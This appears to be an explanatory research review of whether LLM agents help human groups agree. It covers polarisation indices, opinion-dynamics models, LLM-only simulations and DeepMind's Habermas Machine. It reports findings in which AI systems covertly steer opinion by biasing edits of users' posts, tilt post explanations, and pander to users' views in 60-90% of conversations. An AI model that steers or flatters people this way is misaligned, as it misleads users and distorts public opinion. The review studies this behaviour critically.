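# Do language models help human groups agree? Evidence on LLM agents as mediators in opinion networks

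## The claim, the terms and the measures

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change when they hear the views of others. Researchers have recently added large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the groups they study. An LLM agent is a model that reads and writes messages in a group or network. An opinion network is a set of people, some of whom see opinions that others state and may change their own in response. In a hybrid network, some members are people and the rest are LLM agents.

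Several research teams have suggested that LLM agents help people agree. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results in which a half-human, half-LLM network ended less polarised than an all-human one. One reading it offers is that LLMs may be "mediators that accelerate consensus formation" among human participants. The idea goes back to a paper it cites in support of this reading, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). That paper describes tests on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom of the Habermas Machine, a system of LLMs that writes statements of common ground for small groups.

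### Four questions inside the claim

The claim that LLM agents help groups agree raises four separate questions: whether groups agree sooner with an agent than without one, whether their members end up closer together, where their opinions end up, and whether people change their minds or only what they say in public. An experiment can find an effect on one of these and not on another.

Speed is the hardest measure to find in the evidence, even though "accelerate" refers to speed. Tessler and colleagues recorded people's positions before the first round of deliberation and after the last. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, did the same before and after a five-minute group chat. Measurements taken only before and after the chat cannot distinguish a group that settled in the first minute from one that settled in the fifth. Gaubert and colleagues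 recorded opinions in each of eight rounds, which allows a comparison of speed. However, a network that moves quickly and then stalls halfway may look better after three rounds than one that moves slowly but eventually reaches agreement.

Agreement is stronger the closer people end up, and this report uses three distinct terms to describe it. Convergence means that stated opinions move closer together, whatever position they move towards. Consensus means that the members of a group support the same answer or statement. Depolarisation means that opposed opinions become less divided. People who all move from firm views to "it depends" have converged and depolarised, but they have not settled the question.

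An LLM can change what a group agrees on without changing how much its members agree. Parisi and colleagues had groups of three divide a real donation budget between charities. Having an LLM in the chat did not significantly change how far the members agreed, but with one version of the LLM, the average allocation to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than with no LLM. Steering is a shift of this kind, which comes from the agent and not from the members' own views. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, found a similar effect when people and LLM agents had to settle on a description of an abstract shape. Sessions with 12.5% and 75% LLM agents ended with about equally uniform descriptions, but the typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" at 12.5% and "triangle" and "square" at 75%.

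As for private opinion, people in Chen and colleagues' 75% session converged on a final description but reported less agreement with it than people in the 12.5% session did with theirs. Gaubert and colleagues told participants to pick the answer "this group would most likely agree with", so the statements in their network are guesses about the group and reflect participants' own views only indirectly. Tessler and colleagues asked people both how strongly they endorsed the group statement and where they stood on the underlying issue. They point out that a person may endorse a statement because it fairly describes a continuing disagreement.

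### Four roles for a language model

A mediator is appointed to find common ground, usually by writing a statement for the group. A facilitator joins a live discussion to summarise, ask questions or draw people in. A participant agent takes part as an ordinary member with no appointed role. A conversation partner talks with one person at a time, outside any group. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, explicitly distinguishes mediators from facilitators. It covers mediators that write statements for people to approve, and leaves the management of live discussion to other systems or to human moderators.

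The roles differ in what the model sees, what people see of it, and what counts as success. In Tessler and colleagues' study of the Habermas Machine, people wrote their opinions in private. The system drafted many candidate statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the predicted winner. Members then ranked several such statements, criticised the top one and received a revision. A facilitator in a five-minute chat does none of this, and its messages take up some of the time people have to talk. Groups in Parisi and colleagues' second study sent an average of 15 human messages without a facilitator and 14 with one. Facilitators left consensus unchanged, while the Habermas Machine reduced division. These results are compatible given the different roles, but they don't prove that the role made the difference, because the tasks, models and time allowed also differed.

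Participant agents complicate measurement further because their own statements usually count towards the result. Suppose 24 people are split evenly, 12 for and 12 against. If LLM agents that write neutral statements replace six people on each side, the variance of opinion in the network halves, from 1 to 0.5, even though none of the remaining people has changed their opinion. A mediator's text cannot have this effect, because the mediator is not a member of the group. Gaubert and colleagues compute polarisation across all human and LLM positions in the network, so a lower score for the hybrid network need not mean that its people agree more. Calculating the same measure over the human positions alone would remove the problem.

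They also use the word "mediators" for two different roles. The LLM agents in their network had no appointed role. They saw their neighbours' statements, chose one and rewrote it, under instructions similar to those the people received. The success of a system that collects everyone's opinions and takes a vote is weak evidence about an agent that sees at most five statements and passes on one.

Results from one-to-one conversations have a different limit. If a chatbot moves people at both ends of a scale towards the middle, the spread of answers shrinks even though the people haven't heard from each other. Only a group experiment can test whether they would keep their new positions once they were back among friends who disagree.

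### The measures

Gaubert and colleagues used an LLM to label each statement in their network as positive (+1), negative (−1) or neutral (0) on the question of whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. The neutral label also covers statements that present both sides. Write zᵢ for the opinion at position i, N for the number of positions and z̄ for the mean opinion. The polarisation index is the variance:

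P = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²

Because the square of zᵢ is 1 for anyone who takes a side and 0 for anyone neutral, P = s − z̄², where s is the share of positions that take a side. The network of 25 started with 14 positive statements and 11 negative ones, so s is 1, the mean is 3/25 = 0.12, and P = 1 − 0.0144, or about 0.99. With 18 positive and 7 neutral, s and the mean are both 0.72, and P = 0.72 − 0.5184, or about 0.20. With 7 positive and 18 neutral, both are 0.28, and P = 0.28 − 0.0784, again about 0.20. P can therefore be low when most positions have answered yes or when most have given no answer. If all 25 are neutral, P is 0 even though nobody has answered the question.

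Gaubert and colleagues credit the index to Matakos, Terzi and Tsaparas (2017), in *Measuring and moderating opinion polarization in social networks*, but the original formula is different. It takes the mean of zᵢ² without subtracting the group's average, so it measures distance from neutrality. Twenty-five people who all answer yes score 1 on the original index, the maximum, and 0 on the variance. Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, use squared distance from the mean and note the difference. The original index is better for measuring extremism and the variance for measuring agreement, because a group that unanimously holds an extreme opinion is both extreme and in complete agreement.

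Variance has its own weakness on finer scales, because it does not measure whether opinions form camps. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two groups of six people. In the first, opinions are spread evenly from −1 to 1; in the second, three people are at 0.5 and three at −0.5. The first group has the larger sum of squared deviations, 2.8 against 1.5, although most observers would call the second group the polarised one.

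Nor does P depend on who sits next to whom. For that there is the neighbour correlation index, which Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, introduced to detect echo chambers. Let nᵢ be the average opinion of the neighbours of position i, and n̄ the mean of those averages. The index is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of numbers:

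NCI = Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(nᵢ − n̄) / √[Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² · Σ (nᵢ − n̄)²]

The index runs from −1, where people hold the opposite of what their neighbours hold, to 1, where everyone matches their neighbours exactly. Cinus and colleagues describe a score of 1 as a state of perfect echo chambers. The simplest case is two groups with no contact, one all for and one all against. When everyone agrees, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the index is undefined. Gaubert and colleagues therefore cannot be right that a value of 1 means that all participants agree.

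The third measure, group agreement, comes from Tessler and colleagues. If a is the share of a group that agrees with a position to any degree and d the share that disagrees, then

group agreement = 100 × |a − d|

in percentage points. In a group of five, 3 against 2 gives 20, 4 against 1 gives 60, and unanimity gives 100. Neutral members count in the total, so 4 in favour with one neutral gives 80. The steps are coarse: one person who crosses from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, while someone who softens from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" adds nothing. On the −1, 0, +1 coding, group agreement is simply 100 times the size of the mean opinion, which ties it to the polarisation index through the shortcut above.

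The table shows the measures for a five-by-five grid, the layout Gaubert and colleagues used. Each position's neighbours are the positions directly above, below, left and right of it.

| Opinions on the grid | P (variance) | Mean squared distance from neutral | Group agreement | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 positive filling the grid from the top, 11 negative below | 0.99 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.89 |
| 13 positive and 12 negative, alternating like a chessboard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | −1.00 |
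| 24 positive, 1 negative in the centre | 0.15 | 1.00 | 92 | −0.09 |
| 18 positive, 7 neutral | 0.20 | 0.72 | 72 | depends on layout |
| 7 positive, 18 neutral | 0.20 | 0.28 | 28 | depends on layout |
| 25 positive | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | undefined |
| 25 neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The first and third rows show why a high neighbour correlation in a paper is not enough to establish agreement. A grid split into two solid blocks, about as divided as a network can be, scores 0.89, while a grid with a single dissenter scores slightly below zero. The index measures clustering and is informative only alongside a measure of overall spread. In the last row, a wholly neutral network is in perfect agreement as measured by variance, but its group agreement score is no higher than that of a group split down the middle.

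### Controls and runs

To find out whether an LLM agent caused a change, researchers compare groups that have an agent with groups that do not, called the control condition. The comparison is fair if chance alone decides which groups get the agent. This random assignment is meant to keep other differences, such as how stubborn the members are, from being concentrated in one condition.

What an experiment can show depends on what its control condition leaves out. People who use the Habermas Machine also learn what others in their group think, and that alone might bring them together. Tessler and colleagues therefore recruited additional groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. Agreement in those groups did not change. In the second of their two studies, Parisi and colleagues used each group as its own control. Every group of three completed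 one round without a facilitator and one round with each of two kinds of facilitator, in random order.

A run is one complete pass of a group or network through an experiment, and for any question about group outcomes, the sample size is the number of runs. People in the same group are not independent observations, because they react to each other. If one member of a network of 25 coins a persuasive phrase in the first round, it may reach a dozen others by the fourth, and their agreement should then be counted as one event. If N people are divided into groups of m, and ρ is the share of the variation in their answers that lies between groups, their answers provide about as much information as those of N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. With ρ at 0.2, a single group of 24 provides as much information as roughly four independent people.

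Parisi and colleagues state the principle explicitly and treat the three-person group as their unit of analysis, so the 675 people in their second study count as 225 groups. That is a large experiment for this field, but by their own formula they would need 264 groups for an 80% chance of detecting the small effect they had in mind (0.19 of a standard deviation).

Other experiments have much less data at the level of whole groups. Chen and colleagues report differences between their conditions with p-values below 0.001, but each session had 24 places, and the numbers of people per condition (24, 21, 16, 12 and 6) match one session per condition. Their tests therefore measure variation among the members of a session, not variation between sessions with the same mix. Gaubert and colleagues ran their LLM-only network 21 times with the standard instructions, but ran their all-human and hybrid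 networks only once each. The all-human network involved 200 people, with a new person in each of 25 positions in each of eight rounds, but they count as one observation in a comparison between kinds of network.

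## What mathematical models and simulations predict

Experiments on whole networks of people are expensive, but researchers can run a mathematical model as often as they like. They must first specify how people respond to each other and to an LLM agent. The model shows what follows from those assumptions, but researchers can only test whether the assumptions are true with data on people.

### Three rules of influence

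Most models treat an opinion as a number and give each person a rule for updating it. The simplest rule comes from Morris DeGroot's *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). In every round, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j, and each person's weights add up to 1, then

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

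Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, describe when a group reaches consensus and how quickly. If every member can influence every other, directly or through others, and at least one member gives some weight to their own opinion, everyone ends up with the same opinion. That opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions in which the most influential members count most. The weights also determine the speed. Disagreement halves about every ln 2 / (−ln r) rounds, where r is the absolute value of the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. For example, if two people each give weight 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.2 to the other's, r is 0.6 and the gap halves about every 1.4 rounds.

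Real groups often go on disagreeing. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990) allows for this by keeping people partly attached to their first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here λᵢ is person i's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. When λᵢ is 0, the rule is the same as DeGroot's. When it is above 0, the person's starting opinion keeps influencing their later opinions, and the group usually settles with some disagreement left.

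In bounded-confidence models, people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Deffuant, Neau and colleagues' *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), random pairs meet and move closer only if their opinions lie within a threshold of each other. In Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), each person averages all the opinions within the threshold. A wide threshold tends to produce consensus, and a narrow one leaves separate clusters that no longer influence each other.

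### An agent that never moves

Take two people at −1 and +1 who do not hear each other. Each gives weight 0.8 to their own current opinion and 0.2 to an LLM agent whose opinion stays at c. Their opinions follow

x(t) = c + 0.8ᵗ (x(0) − c)

Subtracting one person's opinion from the other's cancels c, so the gap after t rounds is 2 × 0.8ᵗ, whatever the agent's opinion. After eight rounds, the gap is about 0.34.

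| Agent's opinion c | Person who began at −1 | Person who began at +1 | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

The polarisation index of the two people falls from 1 to 0.03 in every row. When c is 0, they meet in the middle, but when c is 1, one person moves to the agent's side and the other does not move. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by the average opinion, but not by the fall in polarisation alone.

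Stubbornness changes how far the gap closes but does not remove this ambiguity. If both people have λ = 0.3 and split the remaining 0.7 in the same 80/20 ratio, each settles at 0.68 times their first opinion plus 0.32 times c. The gap stops shrinking at about 1.36, again for any c. It is already within 0.07 of that value after four rounds, so early progress is a poor guide to whether a group will eventually agree.

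The agent does not need an opinion of its own. Suppose that in each round it reports the average of the two opinions. Each person then moves to

0.8x₁ + 0.2 × (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

or the mirror image of it. The gap shrinks exactly as before, and the average stays where it started. From −1 and +1, this relay is indistinguishable from an agent fixed at 0. From −1 and +0.4 the two differ, because the relay leaves the average at −0.3 while the fixed agent pulls it towards 0.

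A human go-between who reported the same average would produce the same numbers. So would a direct conversation in which each person gave the other a weight of 0.1. In the model, people converge because of the new connection, whether or not a language model provides it. To show that an LLM adds something, researchers would need to compare it with a human go-between and find that people give the LLM more weight or that it reports their views better.

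A mediator makes more difference under bounded confidence. With a threshold of 1.2, the people at −1 and +1 would ignore each other even if they could talk, because they are 2 apart. An agent at 0 is only 1 away from each, so both listen to it. If they give it the same weight of 0.2, the gap between them falls to 1.6, then 1.28, then 1.02. After three rounds the gap is below the threshold, so they would keep converging even if the agent left.

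Under bounded confidence, the agent's position c affects the gap between the two people as well as their average. The agent reaches both people at the start only if c is between −0.2 and 0.2. An agent at 0.5 attracts only the person at +1, and the gap never falls below 1.5. An agent at 1 changes nothing. Researchers can use this to distinguish the models, since DeGroot averaging predicts that a partisan agent reduces polarisation as much as a moderate one. An agent can still steer people under bounded confidence. If it stays at 0 for three rounds and then moves to 0.6, both people are still close enough to listen, and they follow it there.

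### An AI that rewrites messages

An LLM can also influence a network without being a member of it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that edits what one user writes before another reads it. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool of this kind for improving posts.

Their model starts from the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with opinions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Readers respond to the edited opinion f(x) instead of the opinion x that the writer held. In the simplest version,

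f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the position that the AI treats as neutral and 1 − m is the strength of its pull. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, a post at 0.4 reads as 0.43. Substituting f into the updating rule adds a constant pull towards ν for every user, which Tsirtsis and colleagues compare to an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion. It is the agent at c again, except that nobody can see it.

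The effect on the average opinion takes one line to derive if all users are equally stubborn and each exerts as much influence as they receive. Without the AI, the average stays at its starting value X₀. With it, the average X settles where

X = λX₀ + (1 − λ)[mX + (1 − m)ν]

Solving for the shift gives

X − X₀ = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − X₀)

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − X₀), is the average bias from editing everyone's original opinion once. The fraction in front of it is the factor by which the network multiplies that bias. If X₀ is 0.4, the one-off bias in the example is 0.03. The multiplier is 1.9 when stubbornness (λ) is 0.3. It rises to 4.7 when λ is 0.1, which gives a final shift of 0.14. The bias compounds because edited posts move readers, who then write from their new positions and have those posts edited too. When users are very stubborn, the final shift is smaller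 than the one-off bias, with a multiplier of 0.63 at λ = 0.6.

Large multipliers can be misleading. The average can never move past ν, so a bias can grow many times over only if it was small compared with the distance to ν. Under these equations, the AI can also steer a group and depolarise it at the same time. Without the AI, two camps with no contact would stay the same distance apart forever. With the AI, at λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the distance between them falls by 19%, wherever ν lies.

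To test whether real models have such a bias, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine LLMs to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the bias (0.41). On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction, so asking a model for its opinion is not an adequate test for bias in its editing.

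The researchers then estimated f from Gemma's edits and simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users in which the AI edited the posts of 60% of users. The average opinion on abortion moved in the direction of the bias by up to 8.9 times the one-off amount. The follower links were real, but the researchers drew the users' opinions and stubbornness at random. The figure is therefore a prediction of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule on a realistic network, and nobody has observed a shift of that size among actual users.

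Their audit of X's "Explain this post" button suggests that a platform can choose the direction of the bias. They gave 78 posts about abortion to Grok, the model behind the button, using X's published instructions. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's explanatory claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% for pro-life posts. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives".

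### The cost of agreeing

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, asked what agents give up to agree. Their hybrid population mixes agents that follow a Friedkin-Johnsen rule with LLM agents that read and write messages. Unlike a hybrid network, it contains no people. The agents take their starting positions from 5,199 Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. After each round, every agent connects to the five others whose stated opinions are closest to its own original position.

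An agent's cost has two parts, its squared distance from the agents it listens to and its squared distance from its original position. Suppose two agents start at −1 and +1, listen only to each other and weigh both parts equally. If they agree completely at 0, their total cost is 2. The lowest possible total is 1.6, which they reach at −0.2 and +0.2. The total cost of full agreement is thus 25% higher than that of a compromise that keeps some disagreement. Economists call the ratio between the cost agents reach and the lowest possible cost the price of anarchy.

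Populations of LLMs ended up less polarised than populations of rule-following agents, but their price of anarchy was about five times as high. Half of the difference came from agents leaving their original positions. Echo chambers formed in every mixture of the two kinds of agent, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the rule for choosing contacts.

The fivefold figure needs careful interpretation because the rule-following agents choose their opinions to minimise the same score that the researchers use to evaluate every agent. The LLMs receive their original position as text and are never told how much weight the score gives to keeping it, so they would not be expected to do as well. The more useful result is that polarisation can fall because agents abandon their views, which is a reason for experiments on people to measure both polarisation and how far participants move from their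 original views.

### Simulations made only of LLM agents

When every member of a network is an LLM, researchers don't have to write the updating rule. Yazici and colleagues tested whether DeGroot's rule still describes how opinions change in such a network. They placed 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, on networks of different shapes and had them discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds.

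The agents usually came close to agreement, at about the speed that the eigenvalue formula predicts. The formula for the opinion they would settle on correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, neutral or against in 32% of cases, no better than guessing (33%). The subject affected the final opinions more than the starting opinions did. Agents that began in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while those that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, opinions drifted towards being in favour.

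Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated the causes of such drift by studying pairs of agents. In outline, their model of how agent i's opinion changes in one round is

Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ) + other biases

The first term is the pull of the other agent, and the second is the pull of b, the position the LLM tends towards on that topic. Other biases include a drift towards agreeing with any statement, which the researchers detected by asking about each statement and its negation, and a pull towards whatever the opening speaker said first. Across six LLMs and twelve topics, the pull of b was the largest influence for most models, followed by the pull of the other agent. When the researchers trained one model on opinionated messages about climate change, b moved towards the opinions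 in the messages.

If α is zero, the agents don't influence each other, but the distance between them still shrinks by a fraction β in each round because both move toward b. Agreement between copies of one model therefore doesn't show that they persuaded each other.

In other simulations, agents polarised instead of converging. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), thousands of agents chose whom to talk to about US politics. The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on an abortion ban and 0.4% on gun control. The other agents split into left and right camps whose members talked mostly among themselves. The left camp was larger at first. After the researchers told agents to check that their messages and opinions were consistent with their current position, the camps became balanced, but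 the polarisation remained. Piao and colleagues conclude that interaction, not a built-in bias, causes the split. The check may also have contributed, since an agent that rewrites its answer until it matches its current view is harder to persuade.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied the network. Their agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced, a puzzle with no obvious political side. Opinions converged more easily when agents often had neighbours who disagreed with them, while separate camps could survive when agents had mostly like-minded neighbours. On comparable networks, the choice of LLM also changed the outcome substantially.

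Group size also limits agreement. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) had agents choose repeatedly between two equally good options after seeing what the others chose. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, all ten LLMs tended to follow the majority, but less strongly as the group grew. The researchers calculate that the weakest models can agree in groups of up to about 30 and the strongest in groups of about 1,000. The release compares these limits with the 150 to 200 relationships a person can supposedly maintain. Maintaining relationships is a different ability from reaching agreement, so the comparison does not show that LLMs are better than people at the latter.

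Agreement is harder when agents want different things. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a game in which 36 agents had to agree unanimously on red or blue. All of them earned something if they succeeded, but half earned more for red and half earned more for blue. Six open models succeeded in only 7.6% of games. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 71%, but never when the network consisted of tight clusters and the agents could not send messages. A model may coordinate large groups of its copies when they are indifferent between the options, but still fail with 36 copies that have competing preferences.

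### Why the simulations conflict, and what they leave out

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from what the researchers told the agents to do. Yazici and colleagues gave their agents explicit weights for their own and their neighbours' opinions, which is close to telling them to average. Without the weights on agents' own opinions, the standard deviation of final opinions doubled from 0.083 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. Piao and colleagues had agents write messages to persuade others. In Cau and colleagues' debates, an agent that rejected an argument moved a step further away, so opinions could diverge in a way that an averaging rule would prevent. In work reviewed by Jiang and colleagues, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that LLM agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's existing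 view.

The studies also set different standards for agreement. In the game that Jones and colleagues used, the group fails even if 35 of 36 agents choose blue. If those choices are coded as 0 and 1, their standard deviation is 0.16, about the same as the spread that remained among the agents without explicit weights. The results can all be correct because the studies differ in their questions, models, instructions and networks.

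None of these studies measures an effect on people. Copies of one LLM share the same b on each topic, whereas a group of people has no common default from a single training process. The LLM-only arm of Gaubert and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. How people respond to an agent depends on how much weight they give its messages and how attached they are to their first opinions, and conversations between LLMs provide no information about either.

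LLMs and people differ greatly where researchers can compare them. In studies cited by Jones and colleagues, human groups succeeded at similar games between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. Being able to message their immediate neighbours helped people little or not at all, but it helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Jones and colleagues conclude that LLMs may not be suitable substitutes for people in social simulations.

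### The Financial Times simulation

In late March 2026 the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch published an analysis arguing that social media drives people to extremes and that chatbots do the reverse. A week later James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticised the method in UnHerd (2026). By Rosen-Birch's account, Burn-Murdoch used LLMs to simulate users, gave half of them beliefs based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with well-known chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the original opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's response.

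This is one round of the fixed-agent example, with the same weight of 0.2. If a chatbot gave everyone the same answer, the distance between any two users would shrink by exactly 20%. With a weight of 0.05, it would shrink by 5%. The simulation cannot provide evidence about the size of the effect, because the modeler sets that size by choosing the weight.

Whether users' opinions move closer together or further apart depends on how the chatbots replied. Suppose a user with opinion u receives a response of a + ku, where k measures how closely the chatbot follows the user's view. The distance between users' opinions is then multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2k. It falls by 20% if k is 0 and by 10% if k is 0.5. It stays the same if k is 1, because the responses are then as far apart as the users' opinions, and it grows if k is greater than 1.

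Rosen-Birch objects to both parts of the calculation. He writes that Burn-Murdoch took the weight from a study in the journal *Science* of chatbots instructed to persuade, which ordinary chatbots are not. The study appears to be *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. It found information-packed arguments the most convincing, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025). The objection is sound, because the study's estimates depend on how the chatbots argued as well as on who listened. Rosen-Birch also says that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. This criticism of the calculation is weaker, because real chatbots supplied the responses and any flattery in them would have raised k. Simulated users may still draw out less flattery than real ones.

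In *AI Pandering*, another test with simulated users, LLMs played people with various political views, without stating their ideology, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and most strongly when that view was extreme. In the 80/20 calculation, responses like these would do little to moderate the people who have the furthest to move. But because the users were LLMs, the test measured how chatbots respond to people with strong views, not whether those people change their minds.

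## Mediators that write a group statement: the Habermas Machine

In caucus mediation, a mediator meets each side of a dispute privately, then makes a proposal that all of them might accept. The sides need not talk to each other. In the Habermas Machine, two LLMs do the mediator's job. Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, in their summary, held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree. Unlike the simulations, their experiments recorded the opinions of real people before and after they used the system.

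### The 2022 version

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe the predecessor. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, drafted 16 possible consensus statements. A second model, called a reward model, predicted how strongly each person would agree with each draft. The system then chose the draft with the highest predicted welfare, using a formula from economics:

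W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied member. When α is 0, W is the average. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest individual score. Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and would all rate another 5. The first statement ranks higher by average (6 against 5), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (5 against 2). In the experiments, changing α did not reliably change how people rated the statements.

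More than 70% of the time, people preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion by another member of their group 65% of the time, although those members had been giving their own views rather than trying to speak for the group. To check that the statements reflected the particular group, the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions. Those members rated their agreement with the resulting statement 0.47 points lower than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

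In 41% of cases where a question had divided a group, every member supported at least one of the system's statements. People can support a statement without changing their minds about the original question. In one example, the system turned three opinions on lowering speed limits into a statement that the limits were appropriate but needed stricter enforcement. People can all endorse that and still disagree about lowering the limits. Bakker and colleagues asked for positions on the original question only at the start, so their study cannot show whether anyone's position changed.

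### How the Habermas Machine works

The later system keeps the two models and adds a round of criticism. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of up to five has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A version of Chinchilla, trained further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
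3. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, reads one member's opinion and one candidate at a time and gives the candidate a score.
4. The system converts the scores into a predicted ranking for each member, runs a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several winners.
5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves. Their real votes decide which one goes forward.
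6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first statement and the critiques, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

The reward model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. If it gives statements A and B the scores r_A and r_B for some member, the predicted chance that this member prefers A is

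P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time and has a rule for cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also handles near-duplicates, which an LLM produces easily. For example, three of five members might favour a compromise that the model has written in three slightly different versions. If only first choices counted, each version might get one vote, and a rival statement with two votes would win. In two-way comparisons, each version beats the rival 3 to 2.

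Rankings ignore how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, the statement rated 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 wins 4 to 1, and it would still win if the fifth person rated it 4. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, by members of the same team, defends using rankings. It argues that strength of preference is hard to compare between people, and that a system based on it rewards people who exaggerate.

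The essay also reports that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. The small reward model predicted people's preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024 that had no special training for the task. The election's benefit may not carry over to other versions of the design. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a Habermas-style system built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Its statements did not clearly improve as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 50, and a simpler method of picking the best draft did better throughout. Language models scored the statements, so the comparison doesn't show which ones people would have preferred.

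### Human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 people, including those whose ratings trained the models. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators were laypeople who received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for statements the group preferred. The other members read one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

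Length explains at most part of this lead. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and people tended to favour longer ones, but they still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary also lists perceived fairness among the advantages, but the panel's ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority view.

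The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. This is the study's clearest evidence of acceleration, but it shows only that drafting was faster, not that people's opinions converged sooner. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a successor, points out that participants must still read, write and come back as a discussion develops.

Critiques improved the statements. In the three main cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, members chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply favoured whatever they read last, after putting in more work, the researchers had 50 further groups write critiques and then compare revisions that used the critiques with statements from a system that had not seen them. The groups ranked the revisions higher.

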